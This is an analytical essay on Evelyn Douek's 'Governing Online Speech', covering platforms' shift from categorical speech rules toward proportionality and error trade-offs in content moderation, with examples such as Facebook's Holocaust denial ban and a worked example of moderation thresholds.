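# Evelyn Douek's "Governing Online Speech": Proportionality and Probability in Content Moderation

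## The article and the model of speech rights it argues against

Content moderation is how platforms such as Facebook and YouTube write and enforce rules on what their users may post. Evelyn Douek's *Governing Online Speech*, published in the Columbia Law Review in April 2021, argues that the largest platforms had changed how they do this. Douek was then a lecturer and doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School. In their early years, she writes, platforms treated each post as an almost untouchable right and removed it only if it fell into a narrow, predefined exception. By 2021 they were weighing speech against other interests, such as safety and privacy, which Douek calls proportionality. They had also accepted that rules applied to billions of posts will sometimes produce mistakes, so someone has to decide which mistakes to prefer. She calls this probability. She calls the two together systemic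 balancing, because companies do the weighing when they design their systems rather than post by post.

Douek's descriptive claim is that platforms already balance interests and choose which errors to risk, whether or not they admit it. Her normative claim is that this suits online speech better than the old approach did, and that platforms ought to do it openly, giving reasons and disclosing how often they get things wrong. A reader could accept the descriptive claim but dislike the practice, or think that platforms should balance interests but doubt that they really do. Douek comes closer to the second position than her thesis suggests.

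### What the law left open

The First Amendment stops the US government from abridging freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. Facebook can delete a lawful post that no American legislature could ban, and few people want that to change. Douek's examples include graphic pornography and the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch massacre, in which a gunman attacked two mosques in New Zealand. In her view, the First Amendment would not permit a law requiring platforms to remove such material, but a platform that could not remove it would soon become unusable.

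Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, widened this freedom. Under it, a website is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post, and it is also protected when it removes material in good faith. A platform could therefore leave nearly everything up without fearing a lawsuit over each post. Douek argues that lawmakers chose this outcome by creating the immunities so that posts would circulate. She objects to the common description of these years as the internet's laissez-faire period because it implies that the law was absent.

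Companies with this much freedom could have written almost any rules, but the ones they wrote were recognisably American. Part of the reason was commercial, since a social network earns its money from people posting. The lawyers who drafted the rules had also learned American free speech law and drew on it. Steve Huffman, co-founder of the discussion site Reddit, recalled thinking that the people on the Supreme Court were much smarter than he was, so he saw no reason to forbid on Reddit what US law allowed.

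### Rights as trumps, and posts as trumps

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of the idea of rights behind those habits. He argued that rights work like trumps in a card game, where the lowest trump beats the highest card of any other suit. If a person has a right to say something, making society as a whole somewhat better off is not a good enough reason to silence her.

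American courts follow a similar logic through what Douek describes as a two-step categorical approach. A judge decides which category the speech belongs to and then applies that category's rule, which more or less settles the case, so nearly all the difficulty lies in defining the categories. For incitement, the rule comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to provoke imminent illegal action and is likely to succeed. The judge applies this test without asking whether the particular speech did more harm than good, so speech that falls just short stays protected, however vile. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty and called the idea of protecting speech only after weighing its harms and benefits "startling and dangerous".

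Douek calls the platforms' version of this model "posts-as-trumps". YouTube gave its first moderators a single page listing what to remove. Twitter's first rules were 568 words long. Facebook's early standards roughly followed John Stuart Mill in banning speech only where it stoked violence against others. The companies also refused to remove a post merely because it was false, saying they should not be "arbiters of truth". The Supreme Court has taken a similar position, that an open debate will always contain some false statements. This approach appealed to people who had never expected to govern the speech of millions, because it let them sort posts without appearing to judge them.

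Platforms presumed that a post should stay up, and they kept the exceptions few and rule-like. Douek is explicit that this was not free speech absolutism. Every major platform has always removed some speech that the First Amendment protects.

Categorical rules can also restrict speech. Facebook has long had a nearly total ban on adult nudity, under which it has removed paintings, photographs of breastfeeding mothers and a Pulitzer-winning picture of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Campaigners argued over what should count as nudity because moderators took down any picture they classed that way. For political advertising, the same method produced opposite results. Facebook exempted politicians' ads from fact-checking, while Twitter banned political ads altogether in 2019. Both companies wanted to avoid refereeing political disputes, and a blanket rule let them do so.

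These examples show that posts-as-trumps combines a presumption in favour of the speaker with a practice of deciding by category. A platform can drop the presumption and keep the practice, as Facebook did with nudity from early on. The distinction also matters for Douek's main piece of evidence.

### Why the approach gave way

Douek argues that platforms have never been neutral about speech, and that they could credibly decline to judge it only while people believed they were. Their software ranks what each user sees, largely to hold attention, and attention tends to go to novelty and outrage whether or not a post is true. She quotes the free speech lawyer Jameel Jaffer, who observed that users decide what to say on Facebook but that Facebook determines which speech it amplifies and which it suppresses. Sorting speech by category does not avoid value judgments, since somebody has to make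 them when drawing the categories. Critics of First Amendment doctrine have long made the same complaint about judges, but judges do not also decide which speech to amplify.

Public expectations changed as well. Between roughly 2015 and 2020, people came to associate the big platforms with genocide in Myanmar, election interference, mass harassment and terrorist attacks. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey that Douek cites, 66% of US adults said social media companies had a responsibility to remove offensive content. Twitter's general counsel had already conceded in 2015 that free expression means little if abuse frightens people out of speaking. Courts and legislatures were shifting too. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the European Union's highest court required Google to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding information about them. Because platforms tend to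 apply one set of rules worldwide, a law in one jurisdiction can change what users see everywhere else.

Meanwhile, platforms' rules gained more categories and exceptions. Facebook's rule on female nipples acquired exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health matters such as mastectomy, and protest. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook's hate speech rules protected white men but not Black children. Facebook counted race and sex as protected traits but not childhood, and a group defined partly by an unprotected trait lost its protection. In 2020 Reddit had to rewrite a new hate speech rule almost immediately, after the first version exempted attacks on groups "who are in the majority".

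A long list of exceptions is not a failure in itself, and Douek allows that the rival methods converge over time, as rules gather exceptions and open-ended balancing hardens into rules. The narrower and better complaint about the ProPublica case is that moderators were applying a definition that no longer served its purpose, with results that looked absurd to outsiders.

Her remaining explanation is geographical. Most constitutional courts outside the United States decide rights cases by proportionality, which allows a limit on a right if a legitimate purpose justifies a limit of that size. Douek thinks this approach was probably bound to spread to the platforms as more of their users and decision-makers came from countries that use it. She can point to Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, who said in 2018 that the early rules had "likely over-rotated on one value" and that the company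 would now root its rules in human rights law. Otherwise she mostly infers the influence from the resemblance between the platforms' approach and the courts'. This makes it the least supported of her explanations, since Facebook could have arrived at the same rule as Germany without drawing on German court decisions.

### Facebook reverses itself on Holocaust denial

For Douek, the clearest symbol of the change is Facebook's decision in October 2020 to ban Holocaust denial. She contrasts it with the Skokie case of the late 1970s, in which a neo-Nazi group wanted to march in a Chicago suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived. The courts held that the First Amendment barred the authorities from denying the group that right. The American Civil Liberties Union defended the marchers and won, but it lost 30,000 members, as Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *Facebook rethinks Holocaust denial*.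 The march never took place. American lawyers still treat Skokie as one of the great victories for free speech because the courts upheld the principle when doing so was most painful.

Facebook chose to follow Skokie, though no law required it to, and had defended allowing Holocaust deniers on its platform since at least 2009. In July 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, volunteered the policy as an example of the company's principles. He told an interviewer that he found Holocaust denial deeply offensive but would not remove it, because "there are things that different people get wrong" and intent is hard to judge (Fortune, 2018). After an outcry, he added that the best answer to offensive speech was good speech.

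On October 12, 2020, the company gave up this position. In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Monika Bickert (2020), Facebook's vice president of content policy, announced that the hate speech policy would now prohibit "any content that denies or distorts the Holocaust". She cited a documented rise in antisemitism around the world and a survey of American adults under 40, almost a quarter of whom had said that the Holocaust was a myth, that it had been exaggerated, or that they were not sure. At a webcast later that month, she said that the combination of the two had prompted the change, according to Jewish Insider (2020). Zuckerberg wrote that his thinking had evolved as he saw data on antisemitic violence, and that the new line struck "the right balance".

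Douek thinks Zuckerberg's phrase captures the whole shift. In 2018 Zuckerberg treated Holocaust denial as speech that Facebook did not remove unless it called for harm or violence. In 2020 he described a conflict between free expression and harm, and said that evidence of the harm had changed his thinking. Newton adds a reason why the Skokie analogy had weakened. When Newton was a student at Northwestern University, an engineering professor there kept a denialist page on its website, and the university's president left it up in the name of academic freedom. No algorithm recommended that page, and it was not connected to a network of three billion people.

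Enforcement lagged behind the announcement. Bickert warned that training reviewers and software would take time. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions, later described an assessment that found a marked decline since October 2020 in content using terms like "Holohoax". Users still posted denial by replacing vowels with symbols or implying the claim through memes and cartoons.

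### Principle or pressure?

The same events support a less flattering account. The Anti-Defamation League and other civil rights groups had lobbied Zuckerberg for the change, as the Los Angeles Times (2020) noted in *Facebook, in reversal, will ban posts denying Holocaust*. That summer, Holocaust survivors began a campaign that posted one video a day on Facebook, each appealing to Zuckerberg by name. The 75th video appeared the day before the announcement. Greg Schneider, whose organisation ran the campaign, told reporters he believed the survivors' "moral authority" had made a difference, according to PBS. O'Brien (2020), in *Facebook bans Holocaust denial*, placed the decision among several moves against conspiracy theories and misinformation before a US presidential election that was then three weeks away.

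Douek attributes the decision to both public pressure and evidence of rising hatred. The Anti-Defamation League had counted a record number of antisemitic incidents in 2019, so Zuckerberg had new facts to consider, and Newton heard that outside research on the far right had played a part. Nobody outside the company can say how much the pressure and the evidence each contributed.

Facebook's new ban on "any content" that denies the Holocaust is as categorical as its nudity rule. Facebook dropped its presumption in favour of the speaker but continued to decide by category. Douek could reply that the balancing happens when a company writes a rule, so the rule itself can be blunt. German law also bans Holocaust denial, and Germany's constitutional court applies proportionality. In that case, only the reasoning behind the ban can show whether Facebook's method had changed, and the published reasoning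 is thin. Bickert's announcement describes the harm but does not explain why Facebook had to remove the posts rather than label them or show them to fewer people, or what legitimate speech the ban might catch by mistake.

Douek concedes that the timing of the platforms' 2018 bans on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones seemed arbitrary, since his posts were not substantially different from what he had been posting for years. Once Apple moved against him, the others followed. She also notes that the platforms were under immense social pressure when they cut off Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. She cites a 2020 pilot study of Facebook's rule-making in which Matthias Kettemann and Wolfgang Schulz found "some elements of a traditional proportionality test" in the company's method, but she also borrows their phrase about "making rules up". Her own standard is stricter.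 Without transparency and structure, platforms "cannot be applying the proportionality framework correctly", and she thinks that no platform yet explains its rules well enough.

The descriptive claim therefore holds only in a modest form. By 2021 the large platforms were balancing speech against other interests and had begun to say so, but they were not applying proportionality as a court would. This weakens Douek's argument that resisting balancing means ignoring reality. If pressure pushed the companies away from posts-as-trumps, opposing pressure could push them back towards it, as Meta's loosening of its speech rules in 2025 suggests. Her normative claim is unaffected, because outsiders have even more reason to demand an explanation from companies that balance interests under pressure and without a settled method.

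## How proportionality would work for platform rules

Constitutional courts and human rights bodies use proportionality to make governments justify restrictions on speech, one step at a time. Douek wants platforms to take the same steps when they write rules for their users. As she adapts the test, a platform has to satisfy five requirements:

1. Legality: it states the restriction plainly and publicly before enforcing it.
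2. Legitimacy: it says what the restriction is for, and identifies all the interests it weighed.
3. Suitability: it shows that the restriction really does further that purpose.
4. Necessity: it shows that nothing milder would do the job.
5. Proportionality in the narrow sense: the restriction costs speakers no more than the importance of the aim can justify.

The first two requirements, legality and a legitimate aim, are looser for platforms than for states. In human rights law, legality means that a restriction comes from a body entitled to make law, such as a parliament. A platform has no such body, so Douek asks only for clear rules published in advance. States must also choose their aims from a short list in the treaties, which includes public order, public health and the rights of others, while platforms pick their own. Facebook's are authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. A company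 could not use the test without these changes, but the changes also make it easier to pass.

Proportionality is still stricter than asking whether a rule does more good than harm overall. A company could answer that question however it liked without explaining its reasoning. Under the structured test, the company must justify the rule at every step, and a rule that fails any step fails the whole test. If Facebook cannot show that a ban works, for example, it cannot defend the ban by arguing that its purpose is important. Douek relies here on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who thinks these burdens and presumptions separate proportionality from an instruction to consider everything and do the right thing.

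Douek borrows two images from the constitutional scholar Kathleen Sullivan to describe the change from categorical rules to proportionality. Under the categorical approach, the decisionmaker is a taxonomist, who identifies the kind of speech and applies the rule for that kind. Under proportionality, the decisionmaker is a grocer, who weighs competing interests on a scale. Douek thinks proportionality demands much fuller published reasons, because the decisionmaker has to explain what was weighed and why one side was heavier, and can't just point to a definition.

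### The "looting" post

In May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Trump posted a message that included the phrase "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter put it behind a warning screen, while Facebook did nothing. Douek cites the episode because both companies later admitted that they needed to explain such decisions better. She does not apply the test to the post, so the reasoning in the illustration that follows is not hers.

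Suppose each company bans posts that encourage violence and has to decide what to do when a political leader breaks the ban. Twitter was in the better position on legality because it had announced in June 2019 that it might place a notice over a public figure's rule-breaking tweet and reduce its circulation instead of deleting it. Facebook did not announce a similar policy until June 26, 2020, about four weeks after the looting post, so it would have had to improvise a warning screen in May.

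Legitimacy looks easy to establish, since almost anyone would accept preventing violence as a purpose. The company also has to name the competing interests. The weightiest is probably citizens' need to know how their president talks about using force against people in the streets, rather than Trump's own interest. An honest list would also include the company's interests, such as avoiding a fight with the White House.

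The screen's suitability is harder to establish, because readers could click past it and newspapers printed the same words. The screen might still have slowed the post's spread or signalled that such talk is unacceptable, but Twitter would have needed evidence that either effect made violence less likely. Evidence on such measures is mixed. Douek cites research on an "implied truth" effect, in which warning labels on some false headlines lead readers to believe the unlabelled ones more.

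To show necessity, Twitter would compare the screen with the alternatives. If the screen reduced the danger as much as deletion would, deletion was unnecessary. If a short note giving context would have worked just as well, the screen was unnecessary too.

That leaves the narrow question of proportionality, where the president's office is a reason both to restrict the post and to leave it up. He commands armed force, so a threat from him is more serious than the same words from a stranger, but the public also has more reason to read it. Two careful people could go through all five steps and reach different answers, one agreeing with Twitter and the other with Facebook. They would at least know where they disagreed. Research might settle a disagreement about whether warning screens prevent violence, but not one about how much it matters that voters can read a president's threats unobstructed.

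Neither company changed its decision. Twitter said it would not label a tweet if it could not explain why. Zuckerberg accepted that Facebook needed to be more open about how it weighs competing concerns such as safety and privacy.

### What the method might improve

Douek claims three benefits for proportionality. The first is that it acknowledges the interests of people who lose. She quotes the constitutional scholar Jamal Greene, who argues that when rights are treated as trumps, two people with conflicting rights cannot both have one, so each ends up denying that the other has any. A decisionmaker who weighs interests can tell the loser that her interest was real but was outweighed. Douek thinks people are more likely to accept a decision made this way, and she cites research finding that users judge an authority's legitimacy more by its procedures than by whether they won.

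Proportionality also lets moderators consider local circumstances. Douek mentions a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but a Facebook representative explained that the scene was unacceptable in the woman's culture and family, and that someone had shared the picture to harass her. No definition of nudity would cover that photograph, but a moderator who can consider how a picture affects the person in it, given where she lives, has a reason to act.

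Another advantage of proportionality is candour. Douek would rather platforms make value judgments openly, where others can challenge them, than hide them in the definition of a category. She admits that this describes proportionality done well, and that platforms have so far done it "very badly indeed".

The most practical gain is in remedies. Under posts-as-trumps, platforms removed posts that broke the rules and left the rest up, and anything in between looked like a lack of conviction. Under the necessity test, platforms must consider these intermediate measures. They can attach a fact-check or a label saying that someone has manipulated a video. They can stop a post from earning advertising money, block it in one country only, or point readers to a health authority. They can also add friction, meaning small obstacles to sharing, as Twitter did when it prompted users to read an article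 before passing it on. Facebook reduces the distribution of what Zuckerberg calls "borderline content", which comes close to breaking a rule without doing so. Safeguards can vary with the measure too. A platform that adds an information link to every post about 5G owes its users less process than one that closes somebody's account.

Douek treats most of these measures as gentler than removal. Labels plainly are, but reduced distribution is more doubtful. Douek argues that it does not directly impede anyone's ability to speak, and quotes the saying that free speech is not the same as free reach. But while users can usually tell when a post disappears, they may never find out that one reached only a tenth of its normal audience, and they cannot appeal a decision they do not know about. Reduced distribution is milder than deletion if the platform tells the user about it. Otherwise, the platform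 has restricted the user's speech and avoided having to justify it.

### Comparing a line with a rock

Justice Antonin Scalia strongly objected to judges balancing competing interests. In a 1988 case, he compared it to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. A teenager's safety from harassment and a stranger's freedom to mock her, for example, have no common unit of measurement, so a judge who claims to have weighed them has just chosen between them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

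Douek does not try to refute this objection, but she thinks critics exaggerate how arbitrary balancing is and, more importantly, how determinate the alternatives are. She cites Justice Stephen Breyer's observation that judges who write only in terms of categories still implicitly balance harms and objectives. That is a fair answer to anyone who would replace balancing with categories, since somebody had to weigh harms against objectives to decide that threats are punishable and insults are not. It does not show that the weighing is rational, and Douek says she isn't defending the rationality of balancing. She also doesn't want a formula, though other scholars have proposed mathematical ones for the internet.

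Douek could have said more in the method's favour. Most of the test does not require anyone to compare incommensurable things. Whether a company published its rule, whether the rule works and whether a milder one would work as well are questions with better and worse answers, even if the evidence is hard to get. Scalia's objection applies fully only to the last step, and many bad rules would fail before reaching it.

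### Does balancing deny the right?

Dworkin objects on principle. If rights are trumps, a court that weighs a speaker's claim against the benefits of silencing her treats her right as one more interest, when rights were supposed to protect her from that weighing. Free speech lawyers add the practical worry that people who cannot predict the result will keep quiet to be safe.

Douek gives four reasons why systemic balancing need not weaken speech rights. The first is that platforms already balance and cannot avoid it. Denying this only hides the balancing from people who could otherwise argue about it and perhaps reject it. This is a convincing case for disclosure, but it does not answer Dworkin, because the fact that companies already trade away users' speech does not show that they are entitled to do so.

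She also replies that proportionality does not dictate results. The constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson has argued that a court can apply it and still presume that free expression outweighs the reasons for suppressing it. Countries that use the method have arrived at very different speech laws. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, while David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in 2018 that such bans are questionable under human rights law. So a platform could use proportionality to protect speech either strongly or weakly.

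The strongest reply is that the necessity requirement can itself protect speech. A platform that must use the least restrictive means will often have to label a post it would otherwise have deleted, and labelling fits the old American idea that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. Whether this leaves users freer depends on what the platform would otherwise have done. A warning screen is a gain for a post that would have been deleted. But under posts-as-trumps, Twitter might well have left the looting post alone, and having a milder tool available made it easier to act. A platform with more remedies will probably delete less but interfere more overall.

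Her last reply is that the two methods converge over time, as Schauer has argued in detail. This should reassure anyone who expects permanent chaos, but it also limits the benefits she can claim for switching. If the two methods eventually produce much the same results, the benefit is mostly in the reasons that companies give along the way.

A point Douek makes elsewhere in the article offers a better answer to Dworkin. She cites work by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney on how online abuse drives its targets out of public discussion. When one user's posts silence another, both have a claim to speak, so treating speech rights as trumps doesn't settle whose claim should prevail. Dworkin's argument is strongest against appeals to the general good, such as a calmer or more pleasant service, and much weaker when removing one person's speech protects another's. His worry about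 rights therefore still applies to many cases, including most of those in which a platform removes a post because it is bad for business.

### Who holds the scale

The most serious objection concerns who does the balancing. Facebook lacks the constitutional mandate that judges have to decide how far rights extend. Companies also lack the knowledge to make these decisions. Kaye pointed out that they cannot assess threats to national security as governments can, and Douek doubts that people in Silicon Valley are any better placed to decide what public morals require in India. She goes further than most of her critics. Scalia likened balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, and Douek writes that platforms must make that comparison "using only a hammer while wearing a blindfold".

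She nevertheless concludes that "the only way out is through". Governments cannot write and apply rules at the necessary speed and scale, and constitutions would forbid many of the rules that platforms need, so the platforms have to do the balancing themselves. That doesn't make them fit to do it, which is why so much of her case rests on making them explain their decisions.

Users in the United States have few ways to demand an explanation. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) surveys dozens of lawsuits over removed posts and closed accounts, in which plaintiffs argued that platforms were state actors, public forums or common carriers. The courts almost always held that the companies were enforcing private editorial policies. An American platform that adopts proportionality therefore does so voluntarily and can stop at any time.

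The most thorough criticism comes from González Mama, Zara and colleagues, in *What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, a paper from the Argentine research centre CELE. They go through the test and find that each part requires something a company doesn't have. Legality requires a public and participatory way of making law, but platforms rewrite their terms of service alone and whenever they choose. It is also unclear whether strict rules suit online communities, since some successful sites, such as Wikipedia, deliberately run on broad shared principles. Legitimacy requires a closed list of public aims, but a company chooses its own aims, which are commercial. They report that companies tend to merge necessity and proportionality into a vague "risk of harm" and never show that a milder measure would have failed. They conclude that a platform can perform the test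 to "bluewash" its decisions, borrowing the prestige of human rights law without accepting its constraints.

The Oversight Board, which has applied the test most publicly, provides some evidence for this. *Neutral Governance*, a 2021 symposium paper by Dvoskin Dannecker, noted that the Board had by then found a legitimate aim behind Facebook's rules in every decision, including one about its sweeping ban on adult nudity. If every rule meets that requirement, it does not constrain the platform. *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, by the same scholar writing as Dvoskin (2023), argues that human rights standards for platforms give power to experts while appearing to give it to the public. *Expertise and Participation in the Facebook Oversight Board* (Dvoskin 2023) proposes instead that the Board help more civil society groups take part in drafting Facebook's rules and defer to their judgment.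 That would address the missing mandate more directly than better reasoning could, although someone would still have to choose the groups.

Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, argues that a framework built on individual rights cannot deal with collective problems such as discriminatory moderation. She is writing about European law, not Douek's article, but her argument bears on Douek's proposal. Proportionality analysis starts with one person's right and the limits that may be placed on it, while Douek wants to apply it to systems that affect billions of people at once.

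The best-known advocate of the general approach is Kaye. His 2018 report, which came before Douek's article, urged companies to adopt international human rights law as their own standard. As Dvoskin Dannecker recounts, he argued that it would give companies a recognised framework for designing their tools and a common vocabulary for explaining them to users and governments. Douek hopes for something similar from proportionality, but Kaye expects treaties to supply much of the content as well as the steps, whereas she calls proportionality a framework that someone else must fill.

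Douek's critics agree with her more than their conclusions suggest. González Mama and colleagues cite her in support of transparency, which they call a fundamental requirement, and they want to adjust the proportionality test for private companies rather than discard it. The competence objection defeats any claim that a platform's rulings deserve the deference people give a court's, but not the more modest claim that a company's faults are easier to detect when it has to give reasons. This helps little unless someone outside the company can check the reasons.

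### Profit and level of detail

Douek says it is "essentially open" how far a platform may weigh its duties to shareholders and its own speech rights against a user's speech. She suggests using the norms that bind states as a floor, so that a platform that claims to host political debate could not exclude one side of it, but she acknowledges that this settles only the obvious cases. This is a serious gap. If a company may count lost advertising as a cost, it can justify removing almost anything unpopular, and if it may not, it has every reason to present its commercial concerns as safety concerns.

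The other question is how specific the weighing should be. A platform can't apply five steps to each of a billion posts, so it has to apply them to rules. That could mean one assessment for all hate speech, or separate ones for white nationalism, for each country or for each community. Douek says the right level of detail depends on context. A ban on networks of fake accounts can be fairly general because it doesn't depend on what the accounts say, but hate speech varies too much between cultures for such a general rule. She adds that courts with long experience of the test haven't resolved the problem either.

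The result can depend on whether the test applies to a rule as a whole or to each decision made under it. A warning screen for every politician who appears to threaten violence might be proportionate overall but wrong for an opposition leader whose supporters understand her words as a metaphor. González Mama and colleagues press Douek on whether platforms must satisfy the test every time they moderate a post and, if not, what it would mean to "comply". Even when a rule passes all five steps, moderators and software may apply it to posts it was not meant to cover and take them down.

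## How probability enters: choosing which mistakes to make

In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, according to figures that Douek cites. Even if 95% of those decisions were right, Facebook would have made over 50,000 mistakes a day. The 105 million excludes spam and fake accounts, which would bring the total above 2.4 billion. It also excludes content that moderators or software reviewed and left up, and some of those decisions were wrong too.

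Douek argues that more staff and more time would reduce moderation mistakes but never eliminate them. Courts decide far fewer speech cases, with far more time for each, and still get some wrong. Under her principle of probability, a platform has to choose whether to err on the side of removing permitted posts (false positives) or leaving up posts that break the rules (false negatives).

American free speech law settled this question long ago in the speaker's favour. Judges will strike down a law that restricts too much protected speech, even if it also covers much speech that the state may punish. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, whom Douek quotes, wrote that under this doctrine "false-positives are not to be tolerated". A platform can't adopt that rule, because it would have to leave every post up to be sure of never removing a permitted one.

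Douek draws on the work of communication scholar Mike Ananny, who called moderation "a confluence of likelihoods" in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (2019). What happens to a post depends on whether a filter's score crosses a threshold, whether enough users report it in time, and whether the moderator who sees it interprets the rules as other moderators do. Even a ban only makes speech less likely to circulate. When Ananny wrote, Facebook offered its interface in 111 languages but could automatically detect hate speech in only 30.

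"Governing Online Speech" describes an internal discussion at Facebook about whether to remove Alex Jones's Instagram account. Staff noted that at least 30% of an account's content had to break the rules at a given moment for the account to be removed, and that Jones's account fell short. Under a threshold like that, users can protect an account that breaks the rules by also posting enough harmless material.

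### How the software errs

Platforms use two kinds of software to find rule-breaking posts. Matching software compares each upload with a database of material the platform has already classified. It makes mistakes when a new context changes the meaning of that material, as when a news report includes terrorist footage. It also misses altered copies. After the Christchurch massacre, users evaded Facebook's detection by uploading at least 800 visually distinct versions of the video of the attack.

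Predictive software scores previously unclassified posts on how likely they are to break a rule. Developers typically train it on labelled examples. In 2021 Douek described such tools as brittle and easily fooled, and cited research on racial bias in hate speech detection.

The company still has to choose the score at which the software acts. Lowering this threshold catches more violations but also removes more permitted posts, and raising it does the reverse. Douek quotes a study for the European Parliament which found that, at a given level of technical performance, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better software can reduce both, but the company must still choose a threshold.

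### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's users publish 1 billion posts a day, of which 1 million break a rule against harassment. The company can choose one of two thresholds for automatic removal, or remove nothing.

| | Remove nothing | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 | 700,000 | 900,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
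| Permitted posts wrongly removed | 0 | 99,900 | 999,000 |
| Total mistakes | 1,000,000 | 399,900 | 1,099,000 |

With the loose threshold, more than half of the removed posts broke no rule, even though the software wrongly removes only one permitted post in a thousand. Permitted posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many wrongful removals.

The loose threshold makes more mistakes than removing nothing at all, but counting mistakes this way treats a wrongful removal as being as bad as a missed violation. If the company moves from the strict threshold to the loose one, it catches 200,000 more violations and wrongly removes 899,100 more permitted posts, or about 4.5 for each extra violation caught. The loose threshold is therefore better than the strict one only if a missed violation does more harm than about 4.5 wrongful removals.

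Engineers can't determine the acceptable ratio from the data, because it depends on how much the interests on each side matter, which the proportionality test is meant to assess. For credible death threats, 4.5 wrongful removals may be acceptable, but for mild insults that is probably far too many.

The rate also depends on what the company does to the post and how easily the user can undo it. A mistaken label harms a speaker less than a mistaken deletion, so a company can reasonably use a looser threshold for labels. If an appeal system quickly restored half of all wrongly removed posts, the number of lasting mistakes for each extra violation caught would fall from about 4.5 to about 2.2.

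Douek's reluctance to reduce balancing to a formula makes sense here, because a fixed trade-off between kinds of error would count all wrongful removals equally. Ananny points out that engineers model errors in aggregate, while particular people have to live with them. If the software often mistakes one community's dialect for abuse, many of the extra wrongful removals will affect the same people day after day.

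### Masks, child abuse images and spam

Douek opens her article with a ban that was enforced both too broadly and too narrowly. On March 6, 2020, Facebook prohibited ads for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. A month later, the New York Times reported that the company's automated systems were obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. BuzzFeed News found that Facebook was still earning money from scammers' mask ads.

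Critics treated each story as proof of failure. Douek replies that any ban enforced at this scale will produce both kinds of story, and that people should ask how many volunteers Facebook ought to have risked blocking to stop most of the scammers. She is right that anecdotes can't answer that question. But a company that makes many mistakes of both kinds may have poor software, which changing the threshold wouldn't fix. Outsiders need error rates to tell whether the mistakes come from poor software or from a defensible choice of threshold.

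The pandemic also forced the largest platforms to choose publicly which mistakes to make. When they sent their human reviewers home in March 2020, they relied more on software, and Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all warned that they would make more mistakes. They could have used less automation and left more posts up, but Douek thinks spam and dangerous health claims would then have made the services unusable.

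The companies' candour helped at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that usually opposes automated moderation, accepted the decision in the circumstances and pressed the companies to make it temporary. The public became less patient once the predicted mistakes occurred, partly because the companies had not fully explained their choices.

Even when everyone agrees on a rule, someone has to choose a threshold for enforcing it. In December 2019 Cloudflare, which provides internet services to websites, offered its customers a free tool that checks uploads against known images of child sexual abuse. The tool misses altered copies if the matching threshold is too strict and flags innocent pictures if it is too loose. False reports take up the time of people who are already overwhelmed by real ones, so they may also harm abused children. Cloudflare let each customer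 choose its own threshold, and predicted that this would catch more abuse than a single global standard.

Spam filters are Douek's example of a system whose errors people have learned to accept. They work by probability and regularly catch legitimate mail. In the early 2000s, campaigners warned that the filters threatened free speech, but few people worry about this now because almost everyone wants spam gone and the filters have improved. Spam is an unusually easy case, though, because people agree about it more than they do about hate speech or medical misinformation. An email user can also retrieve a message from the junk folder, whereas someone whose post Facebook has deleted must ask Facebook to restore it.

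### Would smaller platforms make fewer mistakes?

Douek argues that breaking up the largest companies would not solve the problems caused by scale, because people would still post as much as before. Ten platforms with a tenth of the posts each, using the same software and thresholds, would make as many mistakes in total as one platform handling all the posts.

The size of platforms still matters, because smaller ones could set different thresholds for different communities, and a user wrongly removed from one could go to another. Douek accepts that structural reforms are probably a necessary part of any wider programme. She argues only that platforms would still have to choose between errors.

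She gives more weight to the worry that companies will use inevitable error to excuse negligence. In August 2020, a militia's Facebook page called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg described the failure to remove the page as an "operational mistake". BuzzFeed News then revealed that users had made 455 reports about an event the page created, 66% of all event reports that day. Moderators had decided that the event broke no rules.

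The Kenosha case suggests a way to separate tolerable mistakes from negligence. A company can fairly call a mistake inevitable if it falls within an error rate the company has measured and defended, but not if hundreds of users reported the problem and its system failed to respond. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they know what the company knew, and in this case they learned it from a journalist.

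Douek therefore asks platforms to publish and defend their error rates, and to build appeals that work. Facebook once removed antiracist skinheads' accounts while trying to purge white supremacists, and restored the accounts after press coverage. She thinks people would accept such mistakes more easily if a reliable process corrected them without press attention.

Companies already have much of this information. Before Facebook extended its ban on dangerous groups to white nationalists, it spent nearly a year on the policy, largely working out what other speech each version might prohibit. Douek concedes that publishing the results of such tests would cost money and invite criticism. Publishing them might also reveal that a company cannot moderate some kinds of content accurately enough. She suggests that violent livestreams may be so harmful, and so hard to detect in time, that platforms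 should not offer live video to everyone.

### Meta changes its preferred mistake

In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would remove less content. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, said it was "time to get back to our roots around free expression". The company would look proactively for illegal content and serious violations, and rely more on users' reports for milder ones.

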